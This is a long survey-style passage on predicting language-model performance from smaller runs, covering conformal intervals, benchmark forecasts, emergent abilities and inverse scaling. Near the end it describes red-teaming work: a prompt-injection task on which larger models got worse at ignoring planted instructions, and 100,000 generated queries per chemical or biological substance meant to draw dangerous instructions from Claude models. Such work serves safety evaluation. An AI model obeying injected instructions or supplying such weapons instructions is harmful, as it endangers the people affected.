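Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from the errors a method has made. The forecaster fits the law to some of the runs and measures its errors on the others, the calibration runs. For a 90 percent interval with nine calibration runs, the forecaster takes the largest of the nine errors and adds and subtracts it around each new prediction. With more calibration runs, the forecaster can discard the very largest errors. The method does not require the errors to follow a bell curve, and it works even if the fitted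 law has the wrong form.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi presented a version for scaling laws at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They measure errors on a logarithmic scale, so the interval is a percentage of the predicted loss. In their simulation, intervals with a 90 percent target had 89.7 percent joint coverage beyond the range of the data. These intervals were necessarily wider than the ordinary ones.

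The method makes an assumption about the runs instead of the formula. *Conformal Prediction with Upper and Lower Bound Models* (2025) gives the standard set-up, in which all observations are independent and come from the same distribution. A slightly weaker condition is enough, namely that the new run is as likely as any calibration run to have the largest error. A planned run 300 times larger than the others doesn't satisfy this, because the forecaster chose it for its size and errors tend to grow with the distance extrapolated.

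The basic method also gives an interval with the same percentage width whether the extrapolation is to twice the compute or a thousand times the compute. On the invented curve, calibration runs below d/300 would have errors of about 1 percent, so the conformal interval at 10d would miss the true loss almost as badly as the regression interval did. The good coverage in the simulation shows that the method can work when the curve continues smoothly, but the proof doesn't extend to a curve that bends.

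Forecasters could come closer to meeting the required condition by calibrating on past extrapolations instead of small runs. They would collect many families of models, predict the performance of each family's largest member from members trained with about 300 times less compute, and use those errors to set the interval for the next 300-fold forecast. This method would require the new family to resemble the old ones. A 95 percent interval needs at least 19 such families, and very few public ones span that range of compute.

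### Can AI systems find better laws?

People devised all the forms described so far, but language models can now choose a formula and fit it to data. According to *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper, *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?*, gave AI agents the results of completed experiments in eight settings and let them choose the formula. One agent, which searched over formulas and fitting procedures together, found laws that extrapolated better than the established human ones on those tasks.

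The newer benchmark has 30 tasks and adds a harder condition. In the original version, an agent gets the results of all the smaller runs at once. In the harder version, it starts with only a list of the resources recorded for each result, usually training compute, and must spend that amount to see the result. In both versions, the agent must find a scaling law that predicts the results of larger, hidden runs. Predictions are scored by R², which is 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are only as accurate as guessing the average of the hidden results every time.

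With all the data, eight AI agents had median scores between 0.72 and 0.75, compared with 0.455 for a standard power law. Meng and colleagues chose tasks on which that power law did badly, so the gap exaggerates the agents' advantage over ordinary practice. The agents' forecasts were also imprecise, with only 19 percent of attempts scoring above 0.9.

When the agents had to buy their data, the medians fell to between 0.24 and 0.57. The share of attempts that did no better than the average, or failed to produce a score, rose from 11 to 32 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best median with free data and the second worst when it had to pay. Claude Opus 5.5 came first in the paid version, typically spending 4 percent of what the full set would have cost. Agents that bought everything did about as well as those that got everything free, so the lower scores came from poor choices of data.

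Most of the agents preferred cheap runs, which tend to be small. To see how much this matters, Meng and colleagues fitted the standard power law to runs chosen by simple rules, with a budget of 2 percent of the full cost. Choosing the cheapest runs in every series gave a median score of −1.46. Spreading the choices across each series' range of costs raised the median to about zero.

One failure came from a task with 22 series of runs on recognising the parts of images. DeepSeek V4 Pro bought eight results in each of four cheap series and used them to settle on an exponent of 0.05. It bought only two small runs in each of 14 others and assumed the same exponent for them. Its predictions went up to 1,000 times the largest amount of data it had bought, and it scored −10.8. Those 14 series accounted for 96 percent of the squared error, and a few larger runs in them could have tested the assumption.

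## Predicting benchmark scores from smaller models

Developers and their customers mostly compare models by benchmark scores, but an accurate forecast of a model's loss isn't enough to forecast its scores accurately. A change of training data can alter a score without altering the loss, because a benchmark tests only a small part of what a model has learned. Scores also have a floor, at the level of random guessing, and a ceiling, so the same fall in loss may raise a score by ten points in the middle of the range and by almost nothing near either end.

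### One step or two

A one-step forecast fits the score directly to compute. Krajewski and colleagues used the law

−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is the score on a scale from 0 to 1. For multiple-choice tests they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0, which turns 62.5 percent on a four-option test into 0.5. Suppose Q is 0.30 and α is 0.2. Ten times the compute raises Q to 0.47, and another ten times raises it to 0.62. The law assumes that scores rise fastest, per doubling of compute, when Q is about 0.37, and that enough compute brings a perfect score. Only the timing and the steepness of the rise are left to fit.

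A two-step forecast goes through a loss, often the task loss, which is the model's loss on the text of the right answers. The first step usually relies on the standard formula, and a common choice for the second is a logistic curve:

score = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the floor, a is the distance from floor to ceiling, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between them, and k sets the steepness of the curve. As with Marin's forecasts for Delphi, the method is appealing because its first step works even while scores are near chance.

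The drawback is that both steps contribute errors:

error in score ≈ slope of the second curve × error in predicted loss + error in the second curve itself

On a hypothetical four-option test with a floor of 25 percent, a ceiling of 100 percent, k = 5 and L₀ = 1.0, the large model scores 62.5 percent if its task loss is 1.0. The curve is steepest there, so an error of 0.03 in the predicted loss changes the predicted score by almost 3 points. At a loss of 1.5, where the score is 31 percent, the same error changes it by less than 1 point.

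The second curve can cause a larger error than the first. Suppose every model in the ladder has a task loss between 1.5 and 1.9. A curve with a ceiling of 70 percent and L₀ = 1.10 differs from the true curve by at most 0.3 percentage points over that range, but it predicts 53 percent for the large model instead of 62.5. Models near chance provide almost no information about the ceiling, just as runs with a high loss provide little information about the irreducible loss.

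### Why the loss on the right answer is not enough

In many multiple-choice tests, the testing software looks up the probability the model gives to the text of each option and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed the calculation from the right answer's probability to the final accuracy to find where the relationship with compute weakens.

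An invented question shows the problem. Three models of increasing size give these probabilities to its four options:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Wrong answers | 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.10, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 |
| Loss on the right answer | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Right answer's share of the four | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Result | Correct | Wrong | Correct |

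The loss on the right answer falls by 0.69 from each model to the next. But the medium model gets the question wrong, because it puts most of the remaining probability on one wrong answer. Even a perfect forecast of the right answer's probability, and of its share of the total probability on the four answers, would not show whether the model answers correctly.

Schaeffer and colleagues looked for this effect in five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly each measure correlated with compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total probability of the available options, only 40 percent of questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each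 answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The Brier score, which gives partial credit for probability on the right answer, did not restore it.

Averaging over many questions may not remove the problem. Moving probability from one wrong answer to another changes the result only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer, so the effects may not cancel. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a forecaster would have to predict the probability of each wrong answer to each question. The probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together with compute, presumably because larger models learn what sort of answer fits. But for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

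This mechanism explains results on single questions better than scores on whole benchmarks. The analysis measured correlations and did not test any forecast. Krajewski and colleagues, using a single training recipe, found that several measures, including the log-probability of the right answer, explained more than 95 percent of the variation in benchmark accuracy. The mechanism matters less as models improve, since a model that assigns more than half of the total probability to the right answer can't get the question wrong.

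### Forecasting an average

Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error rate on 17 benchmarks in two steps. They had noticed that the average error falls exponentially as loss on web text falls, which gives the second step

Err(L) = ε − k·e^(−γL)

where ε is the error rate of a very poor model, and k and γ are fitted. To fit this curve they added a 1.4-billion-parameter model to the five small runs they had used for loss. That one model accounted for about nine tenths of the ladder's compute, and the whole ladder used about a twentieth of the compute of the 6.9-billion-parameter target.

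The table gives the relative errors for that target on three sets of training data, as percentages of the error rate. If a model gets 30 percent of questions wrong, a relative error of 80 percent is a miss of 24 percentage points.

| Training data | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
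| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

The average does better partly because errors on different tasks cancel. If the forecasts for 17 tasks each missed by about 10 points, independently of one another, their average would miss by about 2.4 points. Averaging also combines tasks that improve early with tasks that improve late, so the average improves more smoothly than the individual tasks do. Averaging can't remove an error that all the tasks share, such as a wrong forecast of the loss.

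The 0.05 percent error is partly due to luck. For the heavily over-trained 1.4-billion-parameter model, on the same data, the error in the average was 3.6 percent. When Gadre and colleagues left the larger model out of the ladder, the 0.05 percent error rose to 10.64 percent. Leaving it out raised the extrapolation factor from about 24 to about 280, but their loss forecasts were still accurate to 0.7 percent at that distance.

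From 46 candidate tasks, they kept those on which at least one 154-million-parameter model scored 10 points above chance. This excluded MMLU, on which their models scored close to chance, although they report that including such tasks did not invalidate the result.

A developer who needs more detail than an overall average can group related benchmarks. *SuperValid* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorted 16 benchmarks into six groups, such as code generation and basic mathematics, and used language models to write validation text covering the knowledge each group requires. Loss on this text tracked the group's average score across many public models, with a typical error of about 4 points. It kept tracking the score even when a change of training data partway through a run made ordinary validation loss jump. These results are mostly fits to existing models, so they support using this loss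 in a two-step forecast but do not test the forecast itself.

### Forecasting single tasks

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to predict performance on each task separately, which is harder. Their targets were a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model. The "ladder" of smaller models they used to make the predictions took 1 percent of the targets' compute. They predicted task loss from parameters and data, then used a logistic curve to predict accuracy from task loss. Their forecasts for both models were within 2 points of the actual accuracy on four of eight tasks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and PIQA.

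The forecasts were less accurate on other tasks, missing the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 8.0 points on ARC-Easy and 10.4 on ARC-Challenge. Sampling noise can't be the main cause of the ARC-Challenge error, because it is only about 1.5 points on a test of 1,172 questions. Either step of the forecast could introduce error, and on these tasks the errors from the two steps appear to have compounded. Bhagia and colleagues found that tasks with large forecast errors also tended to have scores that fluctuated between checkpoints. A developer can check the small models for this fluctuation before relying on a forecast.

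Replacing task loss with loss on general web text cut the prediction error on ARC-Challenge from 10.4 points to 0.9 but raised it on HellaSwag from 1.2 to 3.7. The researchers still judged web text the worse choice overall, and task loss did better on the two tasks with the most questions. Someone forecasting a new model's scores would not have known which loss to use for each task.

Krajewski and colleagues blame the two-step method itself. They fitted four kinds of forecast to the same runs and predicted models with up to 6.7 times the compute:

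| Method | Fit to the smaller runs (R²) | Average error on the larger runs |
|---|---|---|
| One step, power law for log score | 0.986 | 1.5 points |
| One step, broken power law | 0.993 | 2.0 points |
| Two steps, straight line from loss to score | 0.943 | 4.4 points |
| Two steps, logistic curve from loss to score | 0.974 | 4.7 points |

(The first two averages are slightly lower than the 2.0 and 2.5 points in their comparison of power laws with and without a break.) They attribute the gap to compounding errors. They also say the two-step forecasts often fit the smaller runs better, which may be true for particular benchmarks, but on average those forecasts fit the smaller runs worse too.

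The methods also differ in how many constants they estimate. The power law has two constants and a fixed ceiling of 100 percent, while the logistic curve has four constants and has to estimate its ceiling from the small models. Bhagia and colleagues tried a fairer comparison by merging their two formulas into a one-step formula. It had larger errors than the two-step version on four of the eight tasks, so neither version was clearly better. Having fewer constants to estimate may matter more than having fewer steps.

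The one-step law also extends to over-trained models if the right-hand side becomes A/N^α + B/D^β. Krajewski and colleagues held out both their largest runs and those with the most data per parameter. The average error was 1.8 points on the held-out runs, compared with 0.9 on the runs used in the fit. But the constants hold only for the data mixture used in the fit. When they trained on web text alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance.

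### Tasks that follow no simple law

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had measured. The scores followed a straight line on only 18 tasks (39 percent), once the loss was suitably transformed. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, were too noisy to read, or improved in a sudden jump.

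The choice of validation text can reverse a conclusion about which training data is better. Gadre and colleagues trained some models on C4, which is filtered English web text, and others on RedPajama, which also contains code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models scored higher at a given loss when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models scored higher when they measured it on a collection of programming languages. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both analyses. A model trained on RedPajama has a low loss on code, so its CoQA score looks poor for that loss.

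The trend can also change with the experimental set-up. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks found in both this collection and another called DataDecide, and the results for three differed between the collections. The trend for CommonsenseQA changed direction in the first collection but followed a clean law in the second, where each question had more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first but none in the second, whose models covered too narrow a range of loss. MMLU scores improved in both, but the shape of the trend and the amount of noise differed.

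The ladder experiments show the same pattern. Among the reported tasks, the two-step forecast of the 7-billion-parameter model did worst on ARC-Challenge, but that task was one of the best for Krajewski and colleagues, whose power law missed by 0.7 points. HellaSwag was easy for Bhagia and colleagues to predict, but it produced errors of up to 82 percent in the other two-step test. Calling a task predictable therefore makes little sense without naming the recipe, the range of models and the form of the questions.

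Lourie and colleagues arrived at the 39 percent figure by judging the shapes of curves. They did not hold out large models and measure the error, so the figure is not a failure rate for forecasts. They counted sudden improvement as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, though a logistic curve may fit it well once the ladder includes models large enough to show the improvement. Many of the 46 tasks were also too hard for most of the models. A larger ladder would probably raise the share of regular tasks, but it would cost more.

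### A predictor trained on other runs

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* handles this variety by using a small neural network instead of a formula. The researchers trained the network on 144 public training runs, each scored on 66 tasks at many checkpoints. It predicts a run's later scores from the scores so far, the compute between them, and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. The current version of the paper reports an average error of 1.99 points on the 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve. The 1.99 figure is slightly lower than the 2.04 quoted earlier.

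The network takes the first 20 percent of a run as input and predicts the rest, so its forecasts extend to at most five times the compute already used. Most of this test is therefore not an extrapolation from small models to large ones. The network was trained on runs of models with at most 1 billion parameters, but it does carry over to larger ones. The test included Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. Even so, a developer would have to complete a fifth of the large run before getting a forecast.

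The comparison with the logistic curve is uneven because each method had information the other lacked. The logistic curve used the true later loss, which no forecaster has in advance, while the network used the run's own early scores. A version of the network using only those scores, without token probabilities, achieved about 90 percent of the improvement.

Scores on some tasks remained hard to predict. On BoolQ, the average error was 5.3 points, compared with 7.0 for a baseline that always guesses the task's average score in the training runs, for a skill score of only 0.25. On HellaSwag, the errors were 0.5 and 6.6, and the skill score was 0.92. A tougher baseline would assume that a score stays where it was a fifth of the way through the run. The network's 80 percent prediction intervals contained 77.6 percent of the outcomes, so they were fairly well calibrated.

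Choosing between two training recipes requires only a ranking. From the first fifth of each run, the network picked the eventual winner 76.6 percent of the time, and the logistic curve 63.7 percent. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also aims to rank models rather than predict their exact scores. It compares models by how they process expert solutions to problems, including graduate-level science and olympiad programming. According to the paper, earlier methods of this kind had not been tried on such problems.

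### Problems that small models cannot solve

Multiple-choice scores are easier to predict from smaller models, because even a weak model assigns some probability to the right option. Mathematics and programming tests require the model to write a solution, and small models may fail every time.

One remedy is to allow many attempts. A model with a 0.1 percent chance of solving a problem has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 tries, so its score is no longer stuck at zero. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used this measure, known as pass-at-k for k attempts, with the Pythia models. They took 128 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 128 competition problems from MATH, and fitted

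−log(pass-at-k) = E + K/C^α

separately for each k. On GSM8K, E falls to about zero by 100 attempts, and α rises from 0.12 at one attempt to 0.38 at 10,000. More attempts therefore bring the curve closer to a pure power law.

They then fitted only the checkpoints below a compute cutoff and predicted the one with the most compute, raising the cutoff step by step. For 1 or 100 attempts on GSM8K, forecasts became reliable once the fit included checkpoints within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the factor was about 30. When the fit included only checkpoints further from the target, the fitted constants were unstable.

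"Reliable" here means an error of about 10 percent in the logarithm of the pass rate. For a model that solves 3 percent of problems, a forecast that far off would be about 2 or 4 percent. Developers also can't directly use a forecast for many attempts to tell how often the model will succeed on its first attempt.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried predicting the pass rate from the probability a model gives to a written reference solution. The constants of the fitted law hardly changed even when the fit used only models with 100,000 times less compute than the target. But the forecasts were no more accurate overall, and they require the large model's probability as an input, which a developer would also have to predict before training.

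A newer method makes the problems easier instead. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give models part of a worked solution, either its opening or a version with some words masked, and vary how much they reveal. Without hints, the Delphi models score at the noise floor on GSM8K until about 10²² FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scores above 7 percent. The researchers then fit one curve to all the results:

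score = max(F, L + (A − L)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the logarithm of compute and H is the strength of the hint. σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. L and A are the curve's lower and upper limits, and F is the noise floor. In the formula, hints substitute for compute at a fixed rate, so results from small models with strong hints help locate the curve for large models without hints. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the real benchmark.

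The largest Delphi model, trained with 10²³ FLOP, solves 25.9 percent of GSM8K. The hinted law, fitted to models with at most a thousandth of that compute, predicted this score to within 3 points. This version of the law used a third kind of hint, in which a second model that has seen the solution influences each word the small model writes. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' scores was 13 points too low, and including models of up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error was 21 points for ordinary curves and 4.3 points for the hinted law.

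These are hindcasts, and van Adrichem and colleagues chose their formula after examining how scores vary with hints across all the models, including the largest. They also reported mainly cases in which some models score zero and others do not. Those cases provide very little information for fitting an ordinary curve, so the improvement would probably be smaller on benchmarks that small models can already do. Even so, the formula predicted scores at a thousand times the compute with an error of 3 points, a much longer extrapolation than the factor of 100 found with Pythia. The 3-point result depended on a stronger second model as well as worked solutions, whereas the two simpler kinds of hint need only the solutions. The obvious next test is to publish such a forecast before the large run begins.

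## Sudden gains, reversals and other failed extrapolations of behaviour

Hints can help a forecaster when small models all score zero. But small models can also show a clear trend that reverses in larger ones. This is arguably worse than scores of zero, because it gives the forecaster a reason to be confident in the wrong answer.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. As training compute increases, scores stay near chance up to some threshold and then rise well above chance.

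"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes the example of an arithmetic test with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at 2 × 10²² FLOP, in the model with 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped at 10²³ FLOP, with 68 billion parameters. A forecaster relying on the GPT-3 result would have expected LaMDA's jump at about a fifth of the compute it took. The real gap may be smaller, because each family has only a few model sizes.

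When performance doesn't improve with scale, researchers can also misdiagnose the cause. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested trying a different design at a similar size. Google's PaLM later kept the basic design and scored well above chance with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute.

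Training techniques can have thresholds too. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and made a 68-billion-parameter model better. A developer who screened techniques on small models would have thrown it out. (Other researchers soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design.)

### Is the jump in the model or in the score?

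Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that researchers create many of these jumps by their choice of metric. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and all ten must be correct. If a model gets each token right with probability p and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Chance of a correct ten-token answer | Expected correct answers out of 200 |
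|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 0.65 | 1.3% | 2.7 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 21 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 120 |

Accuracy per token rises by 15 points at every step, but the score rises by about 1 point, then 9, then 49. The size of the test also matters. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance on each question will score zero on a 200-question test about four times in five. Quanta Magazine reports that when the three researchers gave credit for partly correct sums, larger models got steadily more of the digits right.

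Wei, Tay and colleagues had already found that, on six tasks with sudden jumps, the loss on the right answer improved even among small models whose scores were flat. But they noted that they could not predict from this at what scale the scores would rise. They also pointed out that jumps occur on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an option rather than produce a long answer without errors.

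The usual reply to the objection is that people need the whole answer, since a sum with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) adds that in many policy-relevant settings, the measure that matters may be inherently all-or-nothing.

A forecaster can accept both arguments by extrapolating the smooth measure and converting it back into a score, but the conversion can magnify errors, as in other two-step forecasts. If the forecast accuracy per token is 0.93 and the true value is 0.95, the forecast score on ten-token answers is 48 percent and the real one is 60 percent. On 100-token answers, accuracies of 0.98 and 0.99 per token give scores of 13 and 37 percent. The objection explains why a gain looks sudden, but predicting the score this way requires a very accurate forecast of the smooth measure.

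Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and plotted their scores on 12 tests against pretraining loss instead of size. Scores on eight tests improved smoothly from the start. Scores on the other four stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, whether the model had 1.5, 6 or 32 billion parameters. These four were the MMLU exam, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, the GSM8K mathematics problems and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

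For the two exams, they replaced accuracy with two smooth measures, the probability the model gives to the right option and the Brier score. The probability began to rise only once the loss passed the threshold. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all four options, so lower is better. It improved earlier, but before the threshold it got no better than 0.75, the score for giving every option 25 percent. A model that gives 100 percent to a randomly chosen option averages 1.5, so the early improvement need not reflect any knowledge of the subject.

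Du and colleagues also trained 28 models with up to 6 billion parameters and up to 500 billion tokens, all of which stayed close to chance on the four tests. Neither smooth measure would have given a forecaster early warning on the exams. However, Marin's forecasts for Delphi relied on a smooth measure of MMLU that did improve early, so exactly which probability is measured may matter a great deal.

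The threshold is hard to use in advance because Du and colleagues located it with models that had already passed it, and the figure of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenizer. They also did not try smooth measures on the mathematics problems, where the argument about long answers applies most directly.

### Detecting an ability before it appears

Snell and colleagues looked for early signs by finetuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. A finetuned model rises above chance at a higher pretraining loss than an ordinary one, so the ability shows up in weaker models. The more examples the researchers used, the earlier it appeared. They modelled the score as a flat line followed by a rising one and fitted the loss at which the line turns upward:

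E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

Here D is the number of finetuning examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants. Reducing D to the few examples in a normal prompt gives a forecast of when an ordinary model will acquire the ability.

They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a public family of models. They fitted the law to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored near chance on four benchmarks, and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four predicted turning points fell within 0.1 of the true loss. By dropping the later checkpoints from the fit, they then measured how far ahead the method could see:

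| Benchmark | Compute of the earliest model with the ability, relative to the largest in the fit |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The standard for success was generous. On the refitted Chinchilla law, a loss error of 0.1 at around 5 × 10²² FLOP corresponds to at least a sevenfold error in compute, a larger factor than the forecasts extrapolated over. Many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1. On GSM8K, though, one forecast failed while the forecasts on either side of it succeeded, and three of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints were technically already past the turning point, with scores below 3 percent.

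Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a set of hard programming problems. Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16 percent of them. They predicted that the ability to solve these problems would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta released no LLaMA 2 model that large, so nobody can check the prediction.

Another approach is to measure tiny success rates directly. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, had small models attempt each question until they got it right once or twice, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts. A model that needs 50,000 attempts to succeed once has an estimated success rate of 0.002 percent, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

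They trained two series of models on different data, fitted a scaling law to the success rates of models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and used it to predict the success rates of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. The law has the same form as OpenAI's for GPT-4, but with model size in place of compute. They fitted it once to the average over all questions and once to each question separately. The per-question fit also used the loss on the right answers to help with the hardest questions.

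| Test | Real success rate | Fit to the average | Fit to each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emoji) | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The paper emphasises the first row, where the forecast was off by only 0.05 percent of the true rate. The same method missed by 19 percent on Emoji Movie, so the closer match was probably luck. The extrapolation was also short. The researchers gave each model training data in proportion to its size, so the large model used about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. The method does not work on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide tiny success rates.

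Some tasks did not follow the law even at this resolution. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks that require a model to learn an odd pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, performance improved faster with model size than the law allows. The need to get many steps right cannot explain this, because Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows the law, a task made of several steps improves more slowly than the law predicts. They suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving a task, and that a mechanism that is weak in small models can take over in large ones. A curve fitted to the first mechanism would then be of little use for predicting the second. Their evidence is thin, since they used 20 questions per task and fitted these curves only after the fact.

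Neither method comes close to the thousandfold extrapolation that OpenAI reported for GPT-4's programming scores, though that forecast left out the hardest problems.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 contest that offered up to $100,000 for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. It attracted 99 submissions over two rounds. The organisers tested them on models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, including private models from Anthropic and DeepMind that contestants could not have tuned their tasks to. Eleven submissions won third prizes of $5,000. The organisers awarded no first or second prize because no task showed serious enough real-world consequences.

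McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks by likely cause. The last column shows another team's results on the same tasks with PaLM.

| Likely cause | Example | Trend in PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the instructions | The prompt redefines π as 462, and the model keeps using the usual value | Kept getting worse |
| Imitation of bad reasoning in the training text | From "if P then Q" and "not Q", the model fails to conclude "not P" | Fell, then rose |
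| An easier task distracts from the real one | Asked what a beagle is *not*, the model answers "dog" | Fell, then rose |
| Correct examples that suggest the wrong rule | Hindsight neglect | Fell, then rose |

In the hindsight neglect task, a model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. The prompt first gives ten solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The final question breaks this pattern. In one case, David had a 94 percent chance of losing $50 and a 6 percent chance of winning $5, and he won. Taking the bet was still wrong, because the average loss was $46.70. Small models performed at chance. Models trained with about 10²² FLOP or more did worse than chance, apparently because they had become able to learn from the examples that the answer was "yes" whenever the person won.

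The PaLM results come from *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022), whose largest model had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the original contest. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four of the eleven tasks. It fell and then rose again on six, and rose throughout on one. Extrapolating the earlier trends to five times the compute would therefore have got the direction wrong on most of the tasks. OpenAI later found that GPT-4 did well on hindsight neglect, where its smaller models had got worse with size.

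Wei, Kim and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Small models can do neither the real task nor the distracting one. Medium-sized models can do the distracting one, which pushes their score below chance, and large models can tell the two apart. If this is right, a score well below chance suggests that a model has learned the distracting task, since a model that understood nothing would guess. The score cannot be used to predict how much larger a model must be to recover.

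The recoveries were often partial. On several tasks the largest PaLM model did no better than the smallest. There were only four sizes of PaLM, so one or two models determine the upward part of each curve. The prompt mattered as much as size, since adding one solved example turned the four remaining downward trends into flat or U-shaped ones. A forecast of behaviour therefore has to specify both the model and the prompt in advance.

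An improving trend can also reverse. One winning task tested prompt injection, in which the text a model is given to process contains an instruction it should ignore. As models grew, they first got better at ignoring the instruction, then got worse. Tests of only the smaller models would have suggested that scale was solving the problem.

In early tests on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, larger models gave fewer correct answers. DeepMind's smaller Gopher models scored near chance, but the largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored more than 20 percent above it. Memorisation of training text, another undesirable behaviour, is more predictable. McKenzie and colleagues cite work in which the share of training text that a model memorises rises steadily with the logarithm of its size.

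Newer models still show inverse scaling on some questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports it in the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, on 3.9 to 11.3 percent of the problems in each benchmark. The paper calls the effect very large, but it measures it on problems selected because larger models did worse on them, and that selection would make almost any effect look large. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) constructed tasks on which models do worse when they reason longer before answering, a problem that a trend in performance against model size would not reveal.

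### Forecasting rare behaviour in a finished model

Some failures are too rare to appear in a test of a thousand queries but will appear among the billions that users send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates over the number of queries instead of training compute. The model stays the same, which removes the risk that a larger model will behave differently.

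Their method starts from the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour, which they can estimate even when the model usually behaves well. Most of the risk comes from the few worst queries. If p(n) is the level that only one query in n exceeds, their law is

−log p(n) = K/n^d

where K and d are constants fitted to the ten worst queries in the test. Suppose one query in 100 has at least a 0.01 percent chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1 percent chance. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −log p by 0.75. The law predicts that one query in 10,000 will have at least a 0.6 percent chance, and one in 100,000 at least 2 percent.

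To test this, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to get instructions from Anthropic's Claude models. They fitted the law to 100 to 1,000 queries and predicted the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72 percent of the time. This rose to 86 percent when they used 900 queries to predict 90,000.

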